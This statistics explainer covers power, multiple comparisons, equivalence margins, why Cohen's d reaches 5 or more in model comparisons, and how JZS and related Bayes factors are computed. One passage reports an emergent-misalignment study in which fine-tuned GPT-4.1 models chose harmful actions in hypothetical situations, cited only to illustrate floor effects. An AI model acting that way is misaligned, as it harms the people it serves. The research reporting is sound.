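Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors a difference must reach to be significant at the 0.05 level, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but a t-test estimates it from the data, so the true power with 32 scenarios is 78%, and 80% would take 34. The target is therefore nearly right for a single paired comparison. An unpaired test with 32 scenarios per model would have only 50% power.

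The trouble is that a leaderboard makes many comparisons. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.05 level would probably produce some false positives. Prolific therefore uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but each pair now has to reach a p-value of 0.05/66, or about 0.00076. If someone compares all 12 models on one behaviour, the correction has a drastic effect on power:

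| Test and true difference | Power with 32 scenarios, one comparison | Power after correcting for 66 | Scenarios needed for 80% power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, ordinary d of 0.5 | 50% | 7% | 145 per model |
| Paired, paired d of 0.5 | 78% | 21% | 77 |
| Paired, ordinary d of 0.5, correlation of 0.8 | 99% | 76% | about 34 |

The last row is included because Cohen's medium effect is an ordinary d, which becomes a paired d of 0.79 when the models' scores have a correlation of 0.8. At that effect size, 32 scenarios are almost enough even after the correction. If the correlation is 0.5, the middle row applies. Assessing the target properly therefore requires knowing how strongly the models' scores correlate within a behaviour.

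The benchmark that Petrova and Burden describe falls short of the target. It has 904 scenarios, or about 24 per behaviour, and 24 models, which make 276 pairs. With 24 scenarios, a test for a paired d of 0.5 has 65% power for one comparison and about 5% after correcting for all 276 pairs. A non-significant difference on one behaviour would therefore be very weak evidence that two models behave alike.

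Overall scores are a different matter. With all 904 scenarios, a paired test has 80% power for a d of about 0.15, even after correcting for 276 comparisons. (This treats the scenarios as independent. Scores within a behaviour are probably correlated, which would make the power somewhat lower.)

### The smallest difference that would change a decision

In Prolific's comparison of judges, the scores from Claude Opus 4.5 had a standard deviation of 1.39. If each model's scores on this leaderboard are about that spread out, a medium difference (d = 0.5) is 0.7 points on the five-point scale, roughly the distance between 3rd place (4.53) and 7th (3.82) in Petrova and Burden's ranking. The models in 6th and 18th place are 0.55 points apart, a d of about 0.4, so a difference that Cohen's cut-offs label "small" can span 12 places.

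Whether a difference of 0.55 points matters depends on what someone wants to use the models for, so neither the places nor the label can settle it. The alternative to labels is to set in advance, in the units of the score, the smallest difference that would change a decision.

Medical researchers have several ways of setting thresholds for a meaningful difference. *Benchmarks*, a guide to interpreting effect sizes, describes thresholds based on patients' own reports, such as the change at which they say they have improved significantly. A difference can be real and still fall below any sensible threshold. *Effect Sizes* gives the example of 19-year-olds who will grow an average of one centimetre in the next year, which they can ignore when buying clothes.

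For a choice between two models, the threshold can come from their costs. Take the running example, in which A averages 0.70 and B 0.60. Suppose A costs a company $600 a month more than B, and each extra 0.01 in the average score saves $50 a month in corrections by staff. A is then worth the money only if it is ahead by more than 0.12. If A cost only $250 more, a lead of 0.05 would be enough. The company can compare these thresholds with the 95% confidence interval for the gap:

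| Scores per model | Confidence interval for the gap | Decision if A must lead by 0.05 | Decision if A must lead by 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 500 | 0.075 to 0.125 | Choose A | Unclear |
| 5,000 | 0.092 to 0.108 | Choose A | Choose B |

Cohen's d is 0.5 and the difference is statistically significant in every row. The right choice still depends on the price, which does not affect d.

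The same method works for claims that a cheaper model is as good as an expensive one. A non-significant difference doesn't support such a claim, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin before collecting the data, then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within it. In one example, a lightweight job scheduler is supposed to match the delays of a heavier one to within 2%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to +1.4%, so the claim holds. Krishnamachari prefers to base the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or an energy budget, rather than pick a round number.

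The margin has to suit the scale. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) compared the grades that ChatGPT and Llama gave to school essays with those of human raters. One task was graded from 1 to 6 and the other from 0 to 15. An average error of one point is a fifth of the first range but a fifteenth of the second. A school could choose a margin for each task by working out how large an error must be to change a student's final mark.

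Choosing a margin is harder for a public leaderboard, because its readers face many different decisions. A default label has some appeal there, but a leaderboard could also publish the raw difference with its confidence interval so readers can apply their own margins.

Evaluators can also plan an evaluation around a margin instead of Cohen's default. If the smallest gap that matters is 0.05 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, the target d is 0.25. An unpaired test then needs about 250 scores per model for 80% power, four times as many as for Cohen's medium effect.

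## Why do comparisons between models give d values of 5 or 10?

Cohen's d has no upper limit, because the standard deviation it divides by can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.20 and d is 0.5. With the same gap, a standard deviation of 0.02 would give a d of 5, and 0.01 would give a d of 10. If every score from A were identical and so was every score from B, d would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. (Zero variance causes trouble for the Bayes factor too.)

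Experiments on people rarely produce such values. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson et al., 2025) reports that Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology studies, contains no effect size above 2, even among the original results. People differ in ways that experimenters can't remove, but researchers can remove much of the variation in models' scores by choosing a low sampling temperature, fixing random seeds or averaging many answers. Scores also stop varying when they reach the bottom or top of the scale.

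### Averaging repeated answers

Suppose A's average score is 0.10 higher than B's. For both models, the standard deviation between items is 0.1 and the standard deviation between answers to the same item is 0.3. If each data point is the average of *k* answers to one item, Miller's formula for splitting the variance gives a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{0.1^2 + \frac{0.3^2}{k}}$$

| Answers averaged per item | Standard deviation | d | Label |
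|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.32 | Small |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.50 | Medium |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.73 | Medium |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.96 | Large |

Averaging several answers per item can change the label for d from small to large although neither model changed. Averaging is still good practice, because it makes the estimate of the gap between the models more precise. But a d from a paper that averaged 100 answers per item isn't comparable with a d from a paper that used one. If a paper reports both the variance between items and the variance between answers to the same item, readers can work out d for any number of answers.

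In this example, averaging over answers can't raise d above 1, because the items still differ. But d can be much higher if each data point is a run of the whole benchmark, because all runs use the same items and differences between items no longer add to the spread. With 1,000 items and one answer to each, the standard deviation between runs is 0.3/√1000, or 0.0095, and d is 10.5. With 100 items, d would be 3.3. This d grows with the length of the benchmark, much as t does.

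### A d of 10.98 from 200 news articles

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested how well five language models sort news articles into four topics, and whether solved examples in the prompt help. Every test used the same 200 articles and a temperature of 0, so that repeating a prompt would give the same answer. The paper measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here gives each topic equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 without examples and 0.866 with two, and the paper reports a d of 10.98 for this improvement.

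Dwivedi and Soni warn against taking this number literally. They attribute it partly to the large gap and partly to the near-zero variance when the model was given no examples and failed very consistently. They also note that the scores were far from normally distributed, and suggest reading the d as "so large that the normal-distribution model is inapplicable".

The caution is right, but near-zero variance probably isn't the explanation. Each article is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so a model that gets about half of them right has a standard deviation near 0.5, the highest possible on a 0-to-1 scale. The paper's results for another model, Gemini Flash Lite, are also hard to reconcile with a d based on single articles. Its score rose by only 0.036, with a d of 1.70 and a p-value of 0.23. With 200 articles per condition, a d of 1.70 would give a t of 17 and a p-value close to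 zero.

The published values make more sense if the calculation used the standard error of the F1 score instead of the standard deviation between articles. With 200 articles, that mistake would make d √200, or about 14.1, times too large. If we treat Llama's two F1 scores as the shares of articles it got right, the ordinary d is about 0.8, and 14.1 times that is 11.3, close to the published figure. The improvement is still real and substantial, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores (0.46 to 0.59 and 0.82 to 0.91) are far apart.

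### Fixed seeds and differences of a thousandth

Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, compared two methods for building a robot's map from laser measurements. The map is a grid whose cells each hold the probability of being occupied. One method combines measurements with Bayes' rule and the other with Dempster's rule, which represents ignorance separately. The researchers ran 15 simulations in each of three conditions, with a fixed list of random seeds.

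The Bayesian method did better in all 15 runs on every measure. The nine paired d values ranged from 4.6 to 14.9 in size, yet the raw gaps were only 0.001 to 0.070 on scales from 0 to 1. Berlenko and Krinkin also chose a margin for each measure, within which they would regard the two methods as equivalent. Some of their results are below. (The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and boundary sharpness measures how abruptly the map changes at the edge of an obstacle.)

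| Condition and measure | Raw gap | Paired d | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, Brier score | 0.0056 | 14.9 | 0.01 | Yes |
| One robot, share of cells correct | 0.0013 | 13.5 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Three robots, share of cells correct | 0.0105 | 6.1 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Three robots, boundary sharpness | 0.0701 | 6.0 | 0.03 | No |
| Three robots with noisier sensors, boundary sharpness | 0.0628 | 4.6 | 0.03 | No |

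The three largest of the nine d values come from differences small enough to count as equivalent, while the smallest comes from a difference too large to count as equivalent. Ranking the results by d would therefore mislead readers about which ones matter.

The d values are so large because the differences between the methods hardly vary from run to run. For the share of cells correct with one robot, the standard deviation of these differences is about 0.0001. The differences vary so little because each run's score averages over a large number of cells and pairing removes the variation that the two methods share. In the running example, a correlation of 0.999 between the two models' scores would give a paired d of 11.

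Such large d values are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the d of 13.5 runs from 8.0 to 19.0, while the 90% interval for the raw gap is only 0.0013 to 0.0014.

### Low temperature

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and temperature determines how strongly it favours the likeliest ones. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "yes" 60% of the time under one version of a question and 40% under another:

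| Temperature | "Yes" under version 1 | "Yes" under version 2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 7.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Undefined |

Here, lowering the temperature widens the gap between versions as well as shrinking the spread. But if "yes" were the more likely answer under both versions, then at a low enough temperature the model would output "yes" every time, and the gap would disappear.

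Saynova and colleagues had four language models answer the questions from 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies, collecting 1,000 responses per setup at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. At 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes were above 4, and the largest was 21.6. In other cases the answers varied so little that the researchers couldn't calculate an effect size. Most effects shrank as the temperature rose, but raising it only partly solves the problem because more of the answers become unusable. At 1.5, two of the models gave usable samples for only 5 of the 14 studies.

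A temperature of 0 doesn't always inflate effects. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used this setting to simulate 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some of these people had seen an AI-generated credibility label with each headline. The labels' effect, measured as partial eta squared (a share of variance), was about 0.003 for the people and 0.002 for GPT-5.2. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, it was 0.168. Very roughly, the d values are 0.11 for the people, 0.09 for GPT-5.2 and 0.90 for Llama.

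GPT-5.2's ratings could vary even at temperature 0 because the prompts described different people and headlines. Temperature affects only the variation between answers to the same prompt. In an experiment that repeats one prompt 1,000 times, all of the spread comes from that variation.

### Scores at the floor or ceiling

Even at a high temperature, scores can't vary if every answer is at the same end of the scale. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful more generally. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. In one test, the models chose between a harmless and a harmful course of action in hypothetical situations. The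 researchers asked each type of question 500 times at a temperature of 1.

All three original models had an average of 0.00 for harmful intentions, with a standard deviation of 0.00. The trivia-trained models averaged 0.92 (standard deviation 0.20) and the code-trained models 0.19 (0.36). Vaugrante and colleagues tested the differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and needs no standard deviation. With equal group sizes, d would depend on the version as follows:

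| Version of d | Trivia-trained against original | Code-trained against original |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled standard deviation | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| Glass's delta, original model's standard deviation | Undefined | Undefined |
| Glass's delta, trained model's standard deviation | 4.6 | 0.53 |

The original model is the natural control group, but we can't divide by its standard deviation because it is zero. The pooled version is defined only because the trained models' scores varied. If trivia training had made every answer harmful, the change would have been as large as the scale allows, but all three versions would be undefined because neither group's scores would vary.

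The same trivia-trained models have a smaller d on a test where the original models' scores did vary. In that test, another model rated how harmful their responses to provocative prompts were. The original models averaged 0.07 (0.17) and the trivia-trained ones 0.71 (0.33), for a d of 2.4. The gap between the averages is 1.4 times as large in the intentions test, but d is 2.7 times as large.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had to change their method because of a ceiling effect. They told models that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models then estimated the probability that this person was the doctor. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet first had to estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, it put this probability at exactly 100%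 in all 210 sessions. When it made those estimates last, the median probability it gave was 95%.

Vitali and Banaji had planned their sample size around a d of 0.5, but switched to rank tests and the rank-biserial correlation. To calculate this correlation for two separate groups, each score in the first group is paired with each score in the second. The correlation is the share of pairs in which the first group's score is higher minus the share in which the second group's is higher. It lies between −1 and 1, so it can't grow without limit when the spread is small. The effect of question order on Claude's answers was 0.74 on this scale.

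### Simulated people and real ones

Experiments that ask people and models the same questions show how much of a large d comes from low spread. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had 1,052 American adults take part in five published experiments, then used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant. Some simulations used only demographic facts such as age, race and political views, while others used a two-hour interview, survey answers or both.

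| Subject of the experiment | d among people | d, simulated from interviews and surveys | d, simulated from demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and blame | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.52 |
| Fairness and emotions | 0.37 | 2.71 | 5.61 |
| Intervening in a conflict between friends | 0.90 | 5.18 | 7.38 |
| Harming a dehumanized stranger | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 1.62 | 32.37 |

The median ratio of the simulated d to the human d was 8.2 for the demographic simulations and 4.9 for those with both interviews and surveys. Someone who used the simulated d to plan a study with real people would recruit too few of them, because the required sample size is roughly proportional to 1/d². If d is overestimated by a factor of 4.9, the study would have about 1/24 of the participants it needs.

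Park and colleagues also calculated how much of the excess came from lower spread. The ratio of the two d values is the product of two other ratios:

$$\frac{d_{\text{sim}}}{d_{\text{people}}} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{sim}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{people}}} \times \frac{s_{\text{people}}}{s_{\text{sim}}}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor can be assigned a share of the excess. In the four experiments with a clear effect among people, lower spread accounted for 54% of the excess in the demographic simulations and 36% to 38% in the three kinds of simulation based on interviews or surveys. The rest came from larger gaps between the experimental conditions. If a simulated effect is five times too large and 37% of the excess comes from lower spread, the spread is 1.8 times too small and the gap is 2.8 times too large, so correcting the standard deviation would still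 leave the effect 2.8 times too large.

The d of 32.37 is a special case because all the variation within the two conditions comes from one answer. In the demographic simulations of the experiment on power and trust, 513 of 513 simulated people in one condition chose a certain option, against 1 of 539 in the other. If two people in the second condition had chosen it, d would be 22.9, and if nobody had, d would be undefined. Cohen's h, which can't exceed π, is 3.06 and would fall only to 3.02 with a second such answer.

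One value like this can ruin any later calculation that uses it. Across the five experiments, the demographic simulations' d values had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's. With Cohen's h for the two experiments that had yes-or-no outcomes, the correlation was 0.87. (Five experiments are too few to estimate either correlation well.)

### When a huge d is informative

If the data are roughly normal, a large ordinary d means that the two distributions barely overlap. They share about 1% of their area at a d of 5 and less than a millionth at 10. The difference between 5 and 10 therefore has little practical meaning, since at 5 almost every score in one group is already higher than almost every score in the other.

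Whether the lack of overlap matters depends on the unit of observation. In the example with 1,000 items, A's benchmark score would beat B's in practically every run. But assuming normal distributions, a single answer from A would beat B's answer to a different item only about 59% of the time. Comparing benchmark scores is the way to tell whether a rerun could reverse the ranking, while comparing single answers is closer to what a user would notice.

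In another of Berlenko and Krinkin's tests, they varied the number of robots, with 15 runs each time. I calculated the ordinary d and the percentages below from their means and standard deviations for boundary sharpness:

| Robots | Gap in sharpness | Ordinary d | Chance that a random Bayesian run beats a random Dempster run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.124 | 3.6 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.126 | 1.2 | 80% |
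| 3 | 0.141 | 7.0 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.131 | 3.2 | 99% |

The advantage is about the same size in every row, so a value of d six times as large with three robots as with two doesn't mean that the choice of method matters six times as much. The value of d indicates how far to trust a comparison based on one run of each method. With two robots, such a comparison would put the methods in the wrong order about a fifth of the time.

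A large paired d means that the difference nearly always has the same sign, even if the two score distributions overlap almost completely. Counting wins is a simpler way to show this. The Bayesian method won 15 out of 15 comparisons, which Berlenko and Krinkin calculate would happen about 3 times in 100,000 if each method were equally likely to win.

A report of a huge d should therefore also give the raw gap with its confidence interval, both standard deviations, and the number of answers or items behind each data point. A count of wins, or of scores that overlap, shows how consistent the difference is without assuming a bell curve. Where possible, testing the practical consequences is even better. Berlenko and Krinkin had a program plan 500 routes on maps from the two methods. It found a route 99.8% of the time with either map, and 76% of the routes were identical.

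A comparison can still depend on an arbitrary choice in the setup. To make the comparison fair, Berlenko and Krinkin matched the two methods so that a single measurement would lead to the same probability in both. When they used a different matching formula in the one-robot condition, Dempster's rule produced the sharper boundaries, again in 15 runs out of 15.

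## How is a Bayes factor for the difference between two models computed?

To write the Bayes factor as a formula, let H0 be the hypothesis that two models have the same true mean and H1 the hypothesis that their means differ:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{p(\text{data}\mid H_1)}{p(\text{data}\mid H_0)}$$

The top and bottom of this fraction are marginal likelihoods. A marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over the parameter values the hypothesis allows, weighted by their prior. H0 allows only a difference of zero, while H1 allows many values. Most disputes about Bayes factors are about how much prior weight each of those values should get.

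### Ten true-or-false questions

Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 true-or-false questions correctly. H0 is that the model is guessing, with a success rate of 50%. Under H0, all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely, and 45 of them contain exactly 8 right answers, so the probability of this result is 45/1024, or 0.044.

H1 is that the success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with the same weight on every rate (a uniform prior). Averaging over all these rates would normally take calculus, but a uniform prior makes each of the 11 possible results, from 0 to 10 correct, equally probable. The marginal likelihood is therefore 1/11, or 0.091, and

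$$BF_{10} = \frac{1/11}{45/1024} \approx 2.1$$

The best-fitting success rate, 80%, would make the result 6.9 times as probable as guessing does. The Bayes factor is lower because H1 also puts weight on rates such as 20%, at which a model would get 8 right less than once in 10,000 attempts.

If the model had got 5 right, the Bayes factor would be 0.37, so the data would be 2.7 times as probable under guessing. Researchers often write this as BF01 = 2.7, where BF01 is 1/BF10. A Bayes factor can therefore favour the hypothesis of no difference, which a p-value can't.

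The textbook chapter *Bayes factors* has a similar example with 80 successes in 100 trials. The marginal likelihood is 0.0099 with a uniform prior and 0.02 with a prior that favors rates above 50%, so replacing the first prior with the second would double the Bayes factor against any fixed rate. A more flexible hypothesis, in which the success rate varies from trial to trial, has a marginal likelihood of only 0.00000707 because it spreads its probability over a huge range of possible results.

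To get from a Bayes factor to the probability that H1 is true, we also need to know how plausible H1 was beforehand:

$$\frac{p(H_1\mid\text{data})}{p(H_0\mid\text{data})} = BF_{10}\times\frac{p(H_1)}{p(H_0)}$$

If guessing and not guessing were equally plausible at first, a factor of 2.1 makes the odds 2.1 to 1, so the probability that the model isn't guessing is 67%. If that probability was 10% at first, it rises to 19%.

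### The JZS Bayes factor

For a difference between two means, the usual choice is the JZS Bayes factor, which Rouder, Speckman and colleagues proposed in *Bayesian t tests for accepting and rejecting the null hypothesis* (2009). H0 is a point null: the true standardized difference δ (the value that Cohen's d estimates) is exactly zero. Under H1, δ has a Cauchy distribution centred on zero:

$$p(\delta) = \frac{1}{\pi r\,(1+\delta^2/r^2)}$$

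The prior for δ under H1 is a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Half of its probability lies between −*r* and *r*, so *r* sets the typical size of the difference under H1. The default in Pingouin, a statistics package for Python, is 0.707. With this value, the absolute value of δ has an 18% chance of being below 0.2 and a 22% chance of being above 2 under H1.

The scores' true standard deviation is also unknown, but both hypotheses give it the same prior, so it doesn't favour either of them.

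To calculate the marginal likelihood under H1, it helps to build the Cauchy distribution from normal ones. First draw a positive number *g* at random, then draw δ from a normal distribution with variance *gr*². If *g* has the right distribution, the resulting δ follows the Cauchy curve exactly. For a fixed *g*, algebra can do the averaging over δ, which leaves a single integral over *g* for the computer:

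$$BF_{10} = \frac{\displaystyle\int_0^\infty (1+Ngr^2)^{-1/2}\left(1+\frac{t^2}{\nu(1+Ngr^2)}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2} p(g)\,dg}{\left(1+\dfrac{t^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}}$$

$$p(g) = (2\pi)^{-1/2}\,g^{-3/2}\,e^{-1/(2g)}$$

The formula needs only the t statistic, the sample sizes and *r*, so a reader can apply it to published results. For unrelated groups, *N* is n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B), and the degrees of freedom ν are n_A + n_B − 2. In the running example with 50 scores per model, t is 2.5, *N* is 25 and ν is 98.

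The denominator reflects how probable a t of 2.5 is if δ is zero. In the numerator, t varies more widely, by a factor of √(1 + *Ngr*²), because δ varies too. Here is the Bayes factor for a few fixed values of *g*:

| *g* | Standard deviation of δ under H1 | Widening of t | Bayes factor for this *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.07 | 35 | 0.6 |

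Averaging over all values of *g* gives a BF10 of 3.2, compared with 23 when the true gap is fixed at exactly 0.10, a value chosen after seeing the data. With equal prior odds, a BF10 of 3.2 leaves a 24% probability that the models have the same mean, although the p-value is 0.014.

If both models answer the same items, *N* is the number of items, ν is *N* − 1, and t comes from the paired test. If the scores in the running example are paired and have a correlation of 0.8, t rises from 2.5 to 5.6 and the Bayes factor from 3.2 to about 16,000, with the same means and standard deviations. An implementation can be checked against Pingouin's documentation, which gives a Bayes factor of 26.743 for a t of 3.5 with two unrelated groups of 20, and 17.185 for the same t with 20 pairs.

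Pairing also changes what the prior means, because δ is now the true paired d. With a correlation of 0.8, a paired d of 0.707 corresponds to an ordinary d of 0.45. The default prior therefore puts more probability on smaller gaps between models when their scores are more strongly correlated.

### What the width of the prior does

The next table repeats the unpaired calculation with other values of *r*. It also shows how much of the prior lies between 0 and about 1, because a true d in that range would make the observed data more probable than a true d of zero does.

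| Prior scale *r* | Share of the prior between 0 and 1 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 3.6 |
| 0.707 | 30% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.034 |

The choice of *r* hardly matters between 0.5 and 1. But at an *r* of about 3.3 the Bayes factor falls to 1, and at 100 the same data are 29 times as probable under H0 as under H1. A very wide prior is not neutral, because it puts nearly all its weight on differences of tens of standard deviations. These data fit such differences much worse than they fit a difference of zero.

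Something similar happens if *r* stays at 0.707 and the sample grows while t stays the same:

| Scores per model | Gap that gives a t of 2.5 | p | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.51 |
| 500,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.051 |

In the last row, a significance test rejects the hypothesis of no difference, while the Bayes factor favours it by about 20 to 1. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The two results don't contradict each other mathematically, because the p-value depends only on how unusual the data are under H0, and a t of 2.5 is fairly unusual. The Bayes factor also depends on how well H1 predicts the data, and a d of 0.005 is a poor match for a hypothesis under which values around 0.7 are typical.

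Whether the Bayes factor is the better guide here depends on whether that H1 is plausible. It might be for two unrelated models. But for two versions of one model, where nobody expected more than a tiny change, the factor of 20 is mainly evidence against a large difference.

Such conflicts occur in practice. In *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor*, Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues (2025) calculated approximate Bayes factors for 71,126 results from a registry of clinical trials. Of the 30,790 results with a p-value of 0.05 or less, 4,088 had a Bayes factor that favoured no effect, and the researchers counted 487 cases of the paradox.

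Velidi and colleagues suggest that the 4,088 results are probably false positives, partly because they make up close to 5% of all the results, but that seems too strong. At this threshold, a test of a true null comes out non-significant 95% of the time. Unless researchers reported their results selectively, a registry with about 40,300 non-significant results should contain at most about 42,500 true nulls and 2,100 false positives.

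### Should everyone use the same prior?

A default *r* is useful because it makes results comparable and leaves less room for choosing a prior after seeing the data. It also works for any measure because it is expressed in standard deviations. As the table of priors shows, moderate changes to *r* often have little effect on the Bayes factor.

Critics reply that the prior is part of the hypothesis, so using a prior chosen without regard to the subject matter means testing a hypothesis nobody holds. *Bayes factors* takes this position and quotes a warning from Rouder and colleagues themselves that principled inference "cannot be performed by rigid adherence to defaults". According to the chapter, psychologists have mostly ignored the warning. Pingouin's documentation does suggest a smaller *r*, such as 0.5, for researchers who expect small effects.

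Comparing machine-learning models adds a difficulty, because the standard deviation depends heavily on the unit of observation. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, it was 0.316 for single answers and 0.0095 for the scores of whole runs. The default *r* of 0.707 corresponds to a gap of 0.22 in the first case and 0.0067 in the second, so an analyst who uses it in both cases makes two very different assumptions about the same pair of models.

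### Setting the prior in raw units

One option is to choose the prior on the scale of the scores, as Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked 815 people for their views on AI before and after reading one of five packets of articles. Four packets described either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer terms. The fifth warned of the dangers of AI.

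Hou and colleagues gave the true effect of the wording a normal prior centred on zero. Its standard deviation, τ, was an eighth of the width of the response scale, which they regarded as a small but meaningful effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, τ was 0.5. They then repeated the analysis with τ half as large and one and a half times as large. They treated a factor of at least 3 as evidence for a hypothesis. There were 13 outcomes for each of the two technologies, and the results add up as follows:

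| Width of the prior | Comparisons with evidence of an effect | Comparisons with evidence of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| τ | 0 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| 1.5τ | 0 of 26 | 22 of 26 |

The evidence that wording has no effect depends heavily on the prior. When the observed difference is near zero, doubling the width of the prior nearly doubles the Bayes factor in favour of the null. Hou and colleagues describe their results as generally consistent across the three priors, which is true of the middle column.

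The narrowest prior also looks at least as reasonable as the one they chose. The packet about AI's dangers lowered people's average opinion of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a 42% chance that a change of wording alone has a larger effect, in either direction. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 reduces the chance to 11%.

For two models, a normal prior in raw units has the advantage of a simple formula. If we treat the standard error of the gap as known,

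$$BF_{10} = \sqrt{\frac{SE^2}{SE^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{SE^2+\tau^2}\right)$$

With τ set to an eighth of a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.125, the running example's standard error of 0.04 and t of 2.5 give a Bayes factor of 5.2. A τ half as large gives 4.9, and one 1.5 times as large gives 4.1. An evaluator can choose τ by asking what gaps between such models are realistic, which doesn't depend on how many answers are averaged per item.

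### Reporting a range of Bayes factors

Another option is to avoid choosing a single prior. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the Bayes factor as a function of the effect size that H1 treats as typical. The table of *r* values above is a crude version of this.

Datta and colleagues prefer priors that peak at a chosen effect size on either side of zero and have no weight at zero itself. One of the priors they discuss, the normal-moment prior, makes the calculation easy. Let ω be the effect size at which the prior peaks, and let *T* = *N*ω²/2. If we treat the standard deviation of the scores as known, the Bayes factor is

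$$BF_{10}(\omega) = (1+T)^{-3/2}\left(1+\frac{Tt^2}{1+T}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{Tt^2}{2(1+T)}\right)$$

For the running example with 50 scores per model, this gives:

| Typical true d under H1 (ω) | BF10 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.42 |

A reader who expects moderate differences between models can take the second row, and one who expects huge differences can take the last.

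The approach is especially useful for null results. In one of the paper's examples, 100 observations give a z statistic (a t statistic with a known standard deviation) of 1, so the observed effect is 0.1 standard deviations. With a prior of similar shape, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is about 2.7 if the typical effect under H1 is 0.12, 20 if it is 0.32 and 150 if it is 0.50. The data are therefore strong evidence against a typical effect of half a standard deviation, but provide little evidence about effects near 0.1.

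With a Cauchy prior, the same data reach a factor of 20 only when *r* is about 2.6. The prior peaks at zero, so much of H1 is nearly the same as H0 and the two are hard to distinguish. If H0 is true, BF10 with a Cauchy prior shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. Evidence for a true null accumulates faster under priors with no weight at zero, because they exclude tiny differences from H1. An evaluator who cares about those differences may not want that.

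In *Bayesian estimation supersedes the t test*, Kruschke (2013) proposes estimating the difference instead of calculating a Bayes factor. This produces a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each value of the difference is, given the data and the prior. If nearly all of the distribution lies close enough to zero, the analyst can accept the null hypothesis.

Estimates of δ tend to be much less sensitive to wide priors than Bayes factors are. In the running example, raising *r* from 0.707 to 100 divides the Bayes factor by 95 but only moves the most probable value of δ from about 0.45 to 0.50. For most choices between models, estimating the size of the difference is also more useful than testing whether one exists, since few people doubt that two different models differ at least slightly.

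### The Savage–Dickey ratio

The posterior distribution also provides another way to calculate the Bayes factor. Under H1, we can compare how plausible δ = 0 was before seeing the data with how plausible it is afterwards:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\delta=0\mid\text{data},H_1)}{p(\delta=0\mid H_1)}$$

This is the Savage–Dickey ratio. It is exact when H0 is a special case of H1 and the two hypotheses have matching priors for the other parameters, such as the standard deviation of the scores. In the running example, the density at zero is 0.45 under the default prior and 0.14 under the posterior. The ratio is 0.14/0.45 = 0.31, so BF10 is 1/0.31 = 3.2, as before.

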